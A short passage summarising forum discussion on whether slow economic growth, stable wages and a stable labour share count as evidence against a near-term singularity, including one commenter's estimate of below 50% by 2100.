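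Slow growth is still some evidence against an early explosion. One commenter on the forum post argues that periods of acceleration tend to follow one another, so about 40 years of relative stagnation should push back the expected date by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter puts the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below 50% on economic evidence alone, but sees a meaningful chance that it comes soon.

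Stable wages and a stable labour share are better evidence against an imminent boom in automated production than against a boom in automated research. A research boom could be well under way before it showed up in national statistics.
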